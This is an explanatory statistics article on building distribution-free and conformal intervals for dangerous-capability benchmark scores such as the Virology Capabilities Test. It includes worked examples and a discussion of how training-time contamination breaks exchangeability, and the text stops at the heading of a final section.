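# Distribution-free intervals for dangerous-capability benchmark scores, and how benchmark contamination invalidates them

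## Benchmark scores, split conformal prediction and contamination: the background

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, meant to measure whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Evaluators run the model on the items, grade the answers and report a score, usually the percentage correct. The score has some error because different items or another run could have given a different result, and statisticians express the size of that error as an interval.

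Split conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on earlier data to set the width of an interval. The interval has a stated coverage, which is the probability, over repetitions of the whole procedure, that it contains its target. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but it requires the earlier data and the new case to be alike in a precise sense. This condition can fail if the model has already been exposed to the test items. Conformal intervals for dangerous-capability scores are still a proposal. Researchers have published them for related kinds of AI evaluation, but apparently not yet for this one.

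### The tests and the thresholds

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the biological-risk testing of eight AI companies. Three publicly described benchmarks appeared most often. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, tests troubleshooting of laboratory work with viruses, often using images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their specialities. LAB-Bench, from the research lab FutureHouse, covers general biology work such as designing protocols and reading figures. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry. Closed questions with automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations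 at the time, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outside organisations also run evaluations, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, SecureBio and the RAND Corporation.

Large developers use these results to make decisions under published safety frameworks, which require stronger safeguards or a delayed release for a model that crosses a stated capability threshold. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, observe that these frameworks all use thresholds but differ considerably in how a developer should test whether a model has crossed one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) Their study is not a benchmark, since it compares attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without a model's help. But their recommendation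 to set the criteria in advance and estimate the effect statistically, instead of judging it by eye, also applies to benchmarks.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 shows why the estimate needs an error margin. The company activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections as a precaution because, in the words that Ho and Berg quote, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ruling out a risk means claiming an upper limit, so the score plus an allowance for error has to stay below the threshold. A bare percentage gives no such allowance. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) is a more recent example of benchmarks used to judge risk. Amazon ran four automated tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, alongside studies with human participants to decide whether the model was safe with respect to the company's CBRN threshold.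 It placed the scores within the range typical of frontier models, a comparison in which every score has its own error.

An interval can show how much a reported score might have differed by chance, but it cannot correct a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Ho and Berg point out that a low score is good evidence of low risk, while a high score is ambiguous because question-and-answer tests leave out most of the physical work of making a weapon.

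### Two kinds of interval

Suppose a developer will add safeguards to any model whose success rate on a certain kind of virology question exceeds 50%. It draws 100 questions at random from a very large pool, and the model answers 60 correctly. The developer might now be interested in two different quantities.

One is the model's generalized accuracy, which is its expected success rate over the whole pool of items that the benchmark is taken to represent. This number is fixed but unknown, so an interval for it is a confidence interval. The usual textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 50.4% to 69.6%, which narrowly excludes the threshold.

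The other is the score that a second evaluator would get on 100 fresh questions from the same pool. No one has observed that score yet, so an interval for it is a prediction interval. It has to allow for random variation in both samples of questions, so it is wider, running from 46.4% to 73.6%, and it includes the 50% threshold. The developer can say with some confidence that the model's underlying rate is above 50%, but should not be surprised if a repeat test gives 48%.

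Increasing the first test to 10,000 questions would shrink the confidence interval to about one point either side, but the prediction interval for a fresh batch of 100 would stay nearly ten points either side because the fresh batch is still small.

"Score" often refers to a third quantity, benchmark accuracy, which is the model's expected success rate on the particular items in the benchmark, averaged over the randomness of its answers. If only the 100 questions in the benchmark matter, then how they were sampled adds no uncertainty, and only the variation between runs remains.

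Both calculations above use a bell-curve approximation, which is tolerably accurate for 60 successes in 100 but inaccurate for one success in eight. Distribution-free, finite-sample methods avoid this approximation and are valid at the actual sample size, whatever the shape of the distribution. Split conformal prediction is one such method, and it produces a prediction interval. A distribution-free confidence interval for generalized accuracy requires other methods.

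### Exchangeability

The method's only assumption is exchangeability. Observations Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. For three observations, Paul and Schaffer (2024) express this in *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists* as a string of equalities, in which all six orders of the values have the same probability.

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Suppose a bank holds five items, of which a model can solve two, and an evaluator draws two items without replacement. The chance of drawing a solvable item and then an unsolvable one is 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10, and the chance of the reverse order is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. Order makes no difference, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because drawing a solvable item first leaves fewer for the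 second draw. The chance of drawing two solvable items is 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10, whereas it would be 2/5 × 2/5 = 4/25 if the draws were independent.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example of exchangeable data that come from neither independent sampling nor sampling without replacement. Two observations, each 0 or 1, take the values (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. This distribution is symmetric, so it is exchangeable. It is an even mixture of the two kinds of sampling, and any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. Similarly, if a grading quirk shifts every item's result by the same unknown amount, the results depend on one another but remain exchangeable.

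Exchangeability excludes any systematic difference tied to position. All observations must have the same distribution, so a list whose early entries tend to be easy and late ones hard is not exchangeable. Time series are generally not exchangeable either, and Paul and Schaffer warn that the basic method cannot handle them without modification.

### The procedure

Each observation is a pair (X, Y), where X is what the evaluator knows beforehand and Y is the result to predict. For example, X might be a model's scores on ordinary science tests and Y its score on a virology benchmark. The evaluator chooses a tolerated error rate α, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval, and sets aside n observations with known results as the calibration set. The evaluator then follows these steps.

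1. Fix a predictor f, using only data outside the calibration set.
2. For each calibration observation compute a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the observation fits the prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute error, Sᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)|.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this value q. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
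4. For the new observation, report the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

The coverage guarantee does not require f to be a good predictor. If f is poor, its errors on the calibration set are large, so q is large and the interval is wide. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that coverage holds even in the extreme case where the conformal scores are random noise, though the resulting sets are useless.

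The evaluator's choice of nonconformity score affects how useful the intervals are. Absolute error gives every new case an interval of the same width. Dividing that error by an estimate of each case's noise gives narrow intervals for easy cases and wide ones for hard cases. The signed error, Y − f(X), gives only an upper limit, which may be enough for a threshold decision.

Full conformal prediction uses every observation for both fitting and calibration instead of splitting the data. The analyst tries each candidate value for the unknown result, refits the predictor with that candidate included, and keeps the candidate if its error does not rank too high among all the errors. Paul and Schaffer give an example with ten observations and the plain average as predictor. For a one-sided interval with 50% coverage, they keep a candidate if its error is among the six smallest of eleven, and the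 largest whole number they try that qualifies is 101. The method needs a new fit for every candidate, which is trivial for an average but infeasible for a large language model.

Conformal prediction grew out of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's work on what makes a finite sequence random. His student Vladimir Vovk developed it with Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999, according to the history in Angelopoulos and Bates. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues later brought the method to a much wider audience of statisticians, and their 2018 paper on regression contains the upper bound on coverage given below. Samuel Wilks had studied a related idea in the 1940s, the tolerance region, which is a range meant to hold a stated share of a population.

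### Why the interval covers

To prove this, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new observation, which is unknown until its result arrives. Since f is fixed, every score comes from applying the same function to one observation, so exchangeable observations give exchangeable scores.

Suppose first that no two scores are equal. Rank all n+1 of them from smallest to largest. By exchangeability the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1, for if some rank were likelier for the last observation than for the others, reordering the list would change its distribution. Now the interval contains the new result exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. That happens when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, in other words when its rank is at most k. Hence

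P(the interval contains Y) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, so the coverage also cannot exceed 1−α+1/(n+1). With 99 calibration observations, a nominal 95% interval has a coverage probability between 95% and 96%.

The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new error. With 20 calibration errors, the new error has 21 possible ranks, so for a 95% interval the formula uses the calibration error ranked ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, which is the largest. Coverage is then 20/21, or 95.2%. Without the "+1", the interval would use the 19th smallest error, since 19 is 95% of 20, and coverage would be only 19/21, or 90.5%.

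Ties between scores don't affect the lower bound on coverage, but they loosen the upper bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the excess over the stated level can grow by as much as the probability that the new score equals one of the others. Benchmark data are prone to ties because a right-or-wrong result has only two possible values and a success rate over ten attempts has only eleven. If the predictor is also coarse, many errors coincide, and the interval may cover the true result far more often than its stated level. Adding a tiny random amount to each score breaks the ties.

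The proof requires the predictor to be fixed before calibration starts. If an analyst fits f to some data and then measures its errors on the same data, those errors tend to be smaller than its errors on new data, because the fit has adapted to those particular observations. As a result, q comes out too low, and the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains that calibration measures how well the model predicts data not used in its training, and that exchangeability lets this measurement carry over to future data.

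Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact condition: the calibration data and the new observation must be exchangeable given whatever data went into the predictor. An evaluator can easily violate this by accident. For example, an evaluator who computes the calibration errors of two candidate predictors and keeps the better one has used the calibration set for fitting, so the guarantee no longer holds.

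### An example with 19 errors

Suppose an evaluator has a predictor for virology scores and 19 earlier models on which to calibrate it, and suppose for the moment that those models and the new one are exchangeable. The absolute errors, in percentage points and in order of size, are invented for the illustration:

0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.1, 4.6, 5.2, 5.7, 6.3, 7.0, 7.9, 9.2, 12.5.

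For the new model the predictor gives 41%. The table shows the interval at three levels of coverage.

| Coverage | k = ⌈20(1−α)⌉ | q | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 7.0 | 34.0% to 48.0% |
| 90% | 18 | 9.2 | 31.8% to 50.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 12.5 | 28.5% to 53.5% |

If the safety threshold is 50%, the evaluator can exclude it at 80% coverage and cannot at 90% or 95%.

The width of the 95% interval depends only on the largest of the 19 calibration errors. If the worst forecast had missed by 20 points instead of 12.5, the interval would run from 21% to 61%, even with the other 18 errors unchanged. With 39 calibration errors, the formula uses the 38th smallest, so a single extreme error no longer determines the width by itself.

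Nineteen is also the fewest errors that allow a finite 95% interval. With 18 errors, k = ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19, and there is no 19th error to take. A new error exceeds all 18 old ones with probability 1/19, or 5.3%, so even the largest old error gives only 94.7% coverage. The procedure therefore returns an infinite interval, which for a percentage score means 0 to 100. In general, a finite interval needs (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. That is 9 errors for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. A better predictor doesn't reduce these minimums, because they come from counting ranks and don't depend on the size of the errors.

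### What the coverage averages over

The 95% in the guarantee is marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new observation. Coverage can differ from 95% when either one is held fixed.

Marginal coverage is an average over new observations, so it can hold overall while failing for a subgroup. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B, where the prediction sets always cover for A and never for B. Marginal coverage is 90%, but people in B get no coverage at all. Similarly, if nine in ten benchmark items test general biology and the tenth tests work with dangerous pathogens, an interval procedure for single items could meet its 90% target and fail on every pathogen item, which are the items the evaluator cares about. If there are only a few known groups, the evaluator can fix this by calibrating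 each one separately, but each group then needs at least 19 calibration errors of its own for a 95% interval. A distribution-free method cannot guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous X unless its intervals are too wide to be useful.

An evaluator calibrates only once, and the coverage from that one calibration set may be above or below the average. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the scores never tie, this realised coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. With 19 errors and a 95% target, the interval uses the largest error. Its coverage is below 90% if all 19 errors fall below the 90th percentile of the error distribution, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. So roughly one in seven evaluators who follow the procedure correctly will get "95%" intervals that cover less than 90% of future cases. Angelopoulos and Bates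 suggest that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes; at a 90% target, the realised coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

An evaluator can guard against a bad calibration set by collecting more data. Using the largest of 45 calibration errors as the threshold gives a realised coverage of at least 95% with probability just over 90%, since 0.95⁴⁵ is a little under 0.1. This guarantee requires independent draws. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it cannot hold in general under exchangeability alone, because a shared influence may shift the whole calibration set in one direction.

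The coverage guarantee applies to each new model separately, even when the evaluator reuses one calibration set for several. Suppose the evaluator applies the 19-error interval to ten new models. Each interval has 95% coverage, but all ten hold only if the largest of the 29 errors, old and new together, is among the 19 old ones. The probability of that is 19/29, or about 66%, so at least one of the ten intervals will miss about a third of the time.

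### Contamination

Contamination is a model's exposure to the items of a test. Training-time contamination means that benchmark items, their answers or close variants were in the model's training data. This usually happens when questions posted on a public website are copied into a discussion forum and collected with other web data. Run-time contamination means that the model obtains answers during the test, for example from the web or from files left on the machine. An evaluator can prevent this by cutting off network access and cleaning the test environment, but training-time contamination has already happened when the evaluation begins. The contamination fraction is the share of items in a set to which the model was exposed, and it can differ between the calibration set and later items.

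Exposure matters because the proof requires a predictor that has not been fitted to the calibration data. When the model's own answers or stated confidence serve as the predictions, training the model on those items violates this requirement. The model also performs differently on exposed items than on new ones, so swapping an exposed item with a new one changes the joint distribution, and exchangeability fails. The resulting loss of coverage depends on the contamination fraction and on how much exposure helps the model.

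### Conformal intervals in AI evaluation so far

The closest published work is *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, which predicts benchmark scores that nobody has measured. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge, and built a method that predicts the missing scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Each prediction can come with a conformal 90% interval. They do not recommend giving up the tests, partly because running a benchmark can reveal whether a model may have seen the test data.

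Other projects apply the method to different targets. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) forecasts a composite rating for each of 50 AI agents, which combines benchmark results, adoption, public sentiment and the health of the surrounding software project. It uses 70% of the scoring history for fitting and 30% for calibration. Coverage came within 0.02 of the target, which is encouraging, but this is a measurement on one dataset, and the theorem does not guarantee it because a scoring history is a time series. Intervals from a conventional parametric model were wider than necessary. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts intervals around the ratings that a language model gives when it grades other models' answers.

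*SCALES* (2026) predicts the results of evaluations such as consistency and coherence, with 90% intervals whose width adapts to the input. It tests these intervals by corrupting 20%, 40% and 60% of the input features at random, and they widen as the corruption grows. The widening is a useful warning signal, but it does not restore the coverage guarantee, because corrupted inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data.

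The main practical difference between these projects and a dangerous-capability test is how much data is available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had thousands of scores to calibrate on. An evaluator of a dangerous capability may have only one model's answers to a few hundred questions, or a handful of attempts at a single task. The amount and kind of data determine which of the two intervals the evaluator can construct.

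## The Virology Capabilities Test: an interval for one model on 322 questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) marks each of one model's answers to a fixed set of questions as right or wrong. These are the simplest data an evaluator can have.

### How the test works

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the VCT to measure laboratory know-how that rarely appears in textbooks. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on problems in their own experiments. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the number of experts as 57. Other virologists reviewed and edited each question without knowing its author, and SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. The test excludes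 general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong. In the format used in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), four to ten statements follow, and the model earns credit only if it selects every correct one and no incorrect one. Blind guessing rarely succeeds, since four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023.

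The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, so the experts' low average of 22.1% shows how often a single expert departs from that consensus. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and it is unclear whether the key or the models are wrong.

### Scores since 2025

When the test came out in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8%, and beat 94% of the experts on the questions in their own fields. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. In June Anthropic reported 56% for Claude Mythos 5 and 57% for the earlier Mythos Preview, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* put OpenAI's model at about 54%.

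SecureBio revised the test in July 2026. The new version has 279 questions, 107 of them without images, so its scores are not directly comparable with the older ones. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 107 text-only questions. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Experts had averaged 21.1% on the same questions.

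Anthropic counts a VCT score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. All these models score so far above that threshold that no reasonable margin of error would put them below it. An interval matters more when the score is close to the threshold, or when comparing two models. Thresholds may well move closer to the scores, since AI Frontiers complained in 2025 that some companies were already setting them above the level of virologists.

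### Who has seen the questions

AI developers can access the VCT, though the public cannot. *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks scores on the test, quotes an Anthropic document that describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. A developer that grades its own model by exact match also needs the answer key.

SecureBio lists several protections for its tests in general. It forbids companies to train on any part of them. It adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make a leaked copy easier to find, and it searches for leaked tasks. When it runs a test privately for a developer, it withholds the solutions. It also keeps holdout sets, tasks that no outside organisation receives, and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the shared tasks. This comparison can reveal contamination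 even if a company breaks the ban on training.

### A conformal set for one question

Split conformal prediction can be applied directly to the VCT by treating each question as one observation and predicting whether the model answers it right or wrong, but the resulting predictions are nearly useless.

o3 scored 43.8%, with 141 correct answers and 181 wrong ones, so the best constant prediction for the next question is "wrong". Each calibration question gets a nonconformity score of 0 if the model got it wrong, as predicted, and 1 if the model got it right. For 95% coverage, the method uses the 307th smallest score, because ⌈323 × 0.95⌉ = 307. Only 181 of the scores are 0, so the 307th smallest is 1. The method keeps every result whose score is at most 1, so the prediction set for the next question is {right, wrong}.

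That set always contains the true result, so it gives the evaluator no information. The set would be {wrong} only if at least 307 of the 322 scores were 0, meaning the model answered at most 15 questions correctly (4.7%). It would be {right} only if the model answered at least 307 correctly (95.3%). For any accuracy in between, the set contains both results.

A predictor that used information about each question, such as its topic or another model's answer, could give a one-element set for some questions. To give one for nearly every question, it would need to predict success or failure with about 95% accuracy. Even then, the evaluator would have 322 separate predictions, while safety thresholds apply to a rate.

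### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Computing an interval for the rate first requires choosing between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on these 322 questions, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out this distinction formally.

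A formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows where the two part ways. Suppose a model answers each of n questions K times. The variance of its average score is

(B + W/K) / n,

where B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance of its answers to a single question. For generalized accuracy both terms count. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so B drops out and only W/K remains.

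Repeating the test can therefore remove only part of the variance when estimating generalized accuracy. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

SecureBio's result for GPT-5.5 shows how much the choice of target can matter. SecureBio published the score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, averaged over at least ten runs, without defining the ±. For right-or-wrong answers at 52%, B and W add up to 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.25. Averaging ten runs divides W by ten but leaves B unchanged, so the variance is at least 0.025/322 and the standard error for generalized accuracy is at least 0.9 points. The ±0.3 is smaller than that, so it must describe the variation between runs, which concerns benchmark accuracy.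 A 95% interval for generalized accuracy would extend about five points on either side of the score.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared ordinary averages with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, explains that the usual formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

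The regression gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than plain averaging and separated B from W. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task and more between attempts at the same question on the logic task, so extra runs would help more with the logic task. The regression is not distribution-free because it depends on assumptions about how abilities and difficulties combine, but an evaluator can check some of those assumptions against the data.

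### Four intervals for 141 out of 322

Here are four 95% intervals for o3's generalized accuracy, from one answer per question.

| Method | Interval | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 38.4% to 49.2% | Independent questions; a large sample |
| Wilson | 38.5% to 49.2% | Independent right-or-wrong results; approximate in small samples |
| Clopper–Pearson | 38.3% to 49.4% | Independent right-or-wrong results with one success rate; valid at any sample size |
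| Hoeffding | 36.2% to 51.4% | Independent scores between 0 and 1; valid at any sample size |

The normal approximation estimates the standard error from the observed score, √(0.438 × 0.562/322) = 2.8 points, and goes 1.96 standard errors either way.

Wilson's interval uses the same bell curve but calculates a separate standard error for each possible success rate p. The interval includes every p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/322) of the observed score. At a score of 44% this barely changes the result, but it makes a large difference near 0% or 100%.

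Clopper–Pearson uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit, 38.3%, is the success rate at which a model would get 141 or more questions right only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit, 49.4%, is the rate at which a model would get 141 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. The binomial distribution requires no guess about shape here, because a result that can only be right or wrong is fully described by its success rate, and independent draws from a large pool then give a binomial count. For such results, Clopper–Pearson is already distribution-free and valid at the actual sample size.

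Hoeffding's interval also handles fractional scores, such as partial credit or the average of ten attempts at each question. It is based on an inequality: the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 has at most a 2e^(−2nt²) chance of missing its expected value by t or more. Setting that bound to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40/(2 × 322)), or 7.6 points. The interval is wide because the bound is conservative. With a true rate near 44%, the actual chance of missing by 7.6 points or more is about 0.6%, far below the 5% that the bound allows. Hoeffding's method would need about 628 questions to match the ±5.4 points that the normal approximation gives with 322, so there is little reason to use it for plain right-or-wrong marks.

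With a hypothetical threshold of 50%, the choice would decide the outcome. The first three intervals exclude 50%, and Hoeffding's includes it.

Small differences between models are well within these margins. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library that computes Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and clustered intervals, to reanalyse the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, could be due to chance. The VCT has far fewer questions, so the one-point gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview is no evidence that either is better at virology.

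All four methods treat the 322 questions as random draws from a population, but the questions were not drawn that way. Miller calls this population hypothetical and unseen. It is most naturally read as the set of questions that similar virologists might have written and that would have passed the same review. That set excludes the hazardous material that SecureBio left out, so even a perfect interval would not directly describe performance on that material.

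### Why the scores must have limits

Hoeffding's method works because every score lies between 0 and 1. Without limits of this kind, no distribution-free interval for an average can be useful.

Suppose a test recorded the hours of laboratory work that a model saved, with no maximum. If the model saved nothing in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and a million hours in the remaining one, the true average would be 100 hours. A sample of 322 cases would miss the rare one 97% of the time, and the evaluator would see only zeros. A method that returned an interval near zero after such a sample would therefore nearly always be wrong. The rare case could also be made larger, so a method that covered the average for every distribution would have to return an enormous interval even when the data looked ordinary.

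A conformal prediction interval doesn't have this problem, because it is meant to cover the next result rather than the average. It can exclude an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and still cover 95% of new cases.

### The score on the next hundred questions

An evaluator can also predict the score on a batch of new questions, and here exchangeability alone gives an exact answer. Suppose SecureBio adds m = 100 questions and all 422 results are exchangeable. The model got s = 141 of the first 322 right and will get an unknown number t of the new ones right, for a total of K = s + t.

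Exchangeability means that, for a given K, every way of placing the K correct answers among the 422 questions is equally likely. The probability that exactly t of them fall in the new batch is therefore

C(K, t) × C(422 − K, 100 − t) / C(422, 100),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing cards from a pack without putting them back. The model's underlying success rate does not appear in it.

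The evaluator tries every possible t from 0 to 100. If t were 56, K would be 197, and a random batch of 100 would contain 46.7 correct answers on average. The chance of 56 or more is 2.2%, which is below 2.5%, so the evaluator rejects 56. For t = 55 the chance is 3.2%, so the evaluator keeps 55. At the low end, the chance of 33 or fewer when t = 33 is 3.5%, and the chance of 32 or fewer when t = 32 is 2.3%, so the evaluator keeps 33 and rejects 32. The 95% prediction interval runs from 33 to 55 correct answers, or about 11 points on either side of 43.8%.

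Coverage is at least 95% because, at the true K, the procedure rejects the true t only if it lies in one of the two tails, each of which has a probability of at most 2.5%. This holds for every K and every sample size.

This interval is the closest to conformal prediction of all the intervals for a single model's score. Like full conformal prediction, it tries each candidate result and keeps those that would not be unusual among the known results. With a batch of one question, the two methods coincide. The probability is then 142/323, or 44%, for "right" and 182/323, or 56%, for "wrong". Both are far above 5%, so the set is again {right, wrong}. A batch of 100 is more informative because the luck on individual questions partly averages out. For a fresh test of 322 questions, the interval narrows to about eight points on either side, and as the batch grows without limit, it approaches the Clopper–Pearson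 interval.

SecureBio could use this calculation in its holdout comparisons. If it had set aside 100 questions at random from the same collection, a model that scored 43.8% on the other 322 should score between 33% and 55% on those 100. A holdout score of 28% would suggest that the gap was not due to chance alone, and exposure to the shared questions would be an obvious possible cause.

### Where the normal approximation fails

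At 141 out of 322, the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, agrees with Wilson's interval to within about a tenth of a percentage point. To compare intervals on smaller tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. They simulated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) at each rate and counted how often each interval contained the true rate.

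With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers to estimate the error, also had coverage below the stated level. Wilson's interval came close to that level, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible.

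The normal approximation fails worst near 0% and 100%, and developers hope for low scores on dangerous-capability tests. If a model gets 0 out of 20, the approximation gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never succeed. Wilson's upper limit is 16.1%, Clopper–Pearson's is 16.8% and Hoeffding's is 30.4%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide, which is reasonable advice for comparing products. But their coverage figures average over all success rates, and Wilson's interval can do much worse at particular ones. With 20 questions and a true rate of 0.88%, it contains the true rate only 84% of the time, because a single correct answer puts its lower limit just above that rate. Clopper–Pearson contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. That guarantee seems worth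 the extra width, a fraction of a percentage point, when the claim is that a model is below a danger threshold.

### Questions that share a source

All these intervals treat the questions as independent, but questions with a common origin tend to stand or fall together. Miller's correction adds their shared variation to the usual standard error:

SE²(corrected) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

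The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same source. Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two questions' scores, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum is close to zero if scores within a source are unrelated, while each source counts as a single observation if its scores are identical.

Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it made the standard error 3.05 times as large. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages, the standard error became 1.88 times as large, and on the reading test RACE-H it grew by only a tenth.

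VCT questions may also be related, since each expert contributed several, presumably often about the same techniques. If every expert wrote five questions, and results on the same expert's questions had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the margin for o3 would rise from 5.4 to 7.3 points. The 0.2 is invented, and an evaluator would have to estimate the real correlation from the question-level results. The batch interval remains valid for a random holdout from the same collection, but it would be too narrow for 100 questions from a new group of experts, because those results would not be exchangeable with the old ones.

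World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, has this structure by design. Its 96 questions belong to 46 research scenarios with one to six questions each. Beam scored 37.9%. Treating the 96 questions as independent gives a margin of about 9.7 points, but if the results within each scenario always agreed, the margin would be 14 points or more.

Repeated answers to one question form a group as well. Reflection AI ran each of the 107 text-only VCT questions three times and pooled the 321 attempts. If someone treated those attempts as independent, Beam's 52% would have a margin of 5.5 points. If Beam gave the same answer every time, the extra attempts would add no information and the margin would be 9.5 points. The right figure lies between the two. (For repeated attempts at a single task, the question of what population they represent is different again.)

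Miller's correction relies on having many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it still left coverage too low when the test was small. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups reached the stated coverage level.

Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual intervals ignore variation from the wording of the prompt, the randomness setting and the choice of AI grader. Adding questions makes their coverage worse, because the intervals narrow around a score that a different set-up would have moved. The VCT's exact-match marking needs no AI grader, but its scores still depend on other details of the set-up. In Reflection AI's tests, the prompt showed the answer format with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Models were meant to replace the whole placeholder with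 their selections, but some kept the dollar sign. The marking software treated those answers as missing, so Reflection AI removed the sign before marking.

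## Claude Mythos 5 on a virus-shell prediction task: an interval from eight attempts

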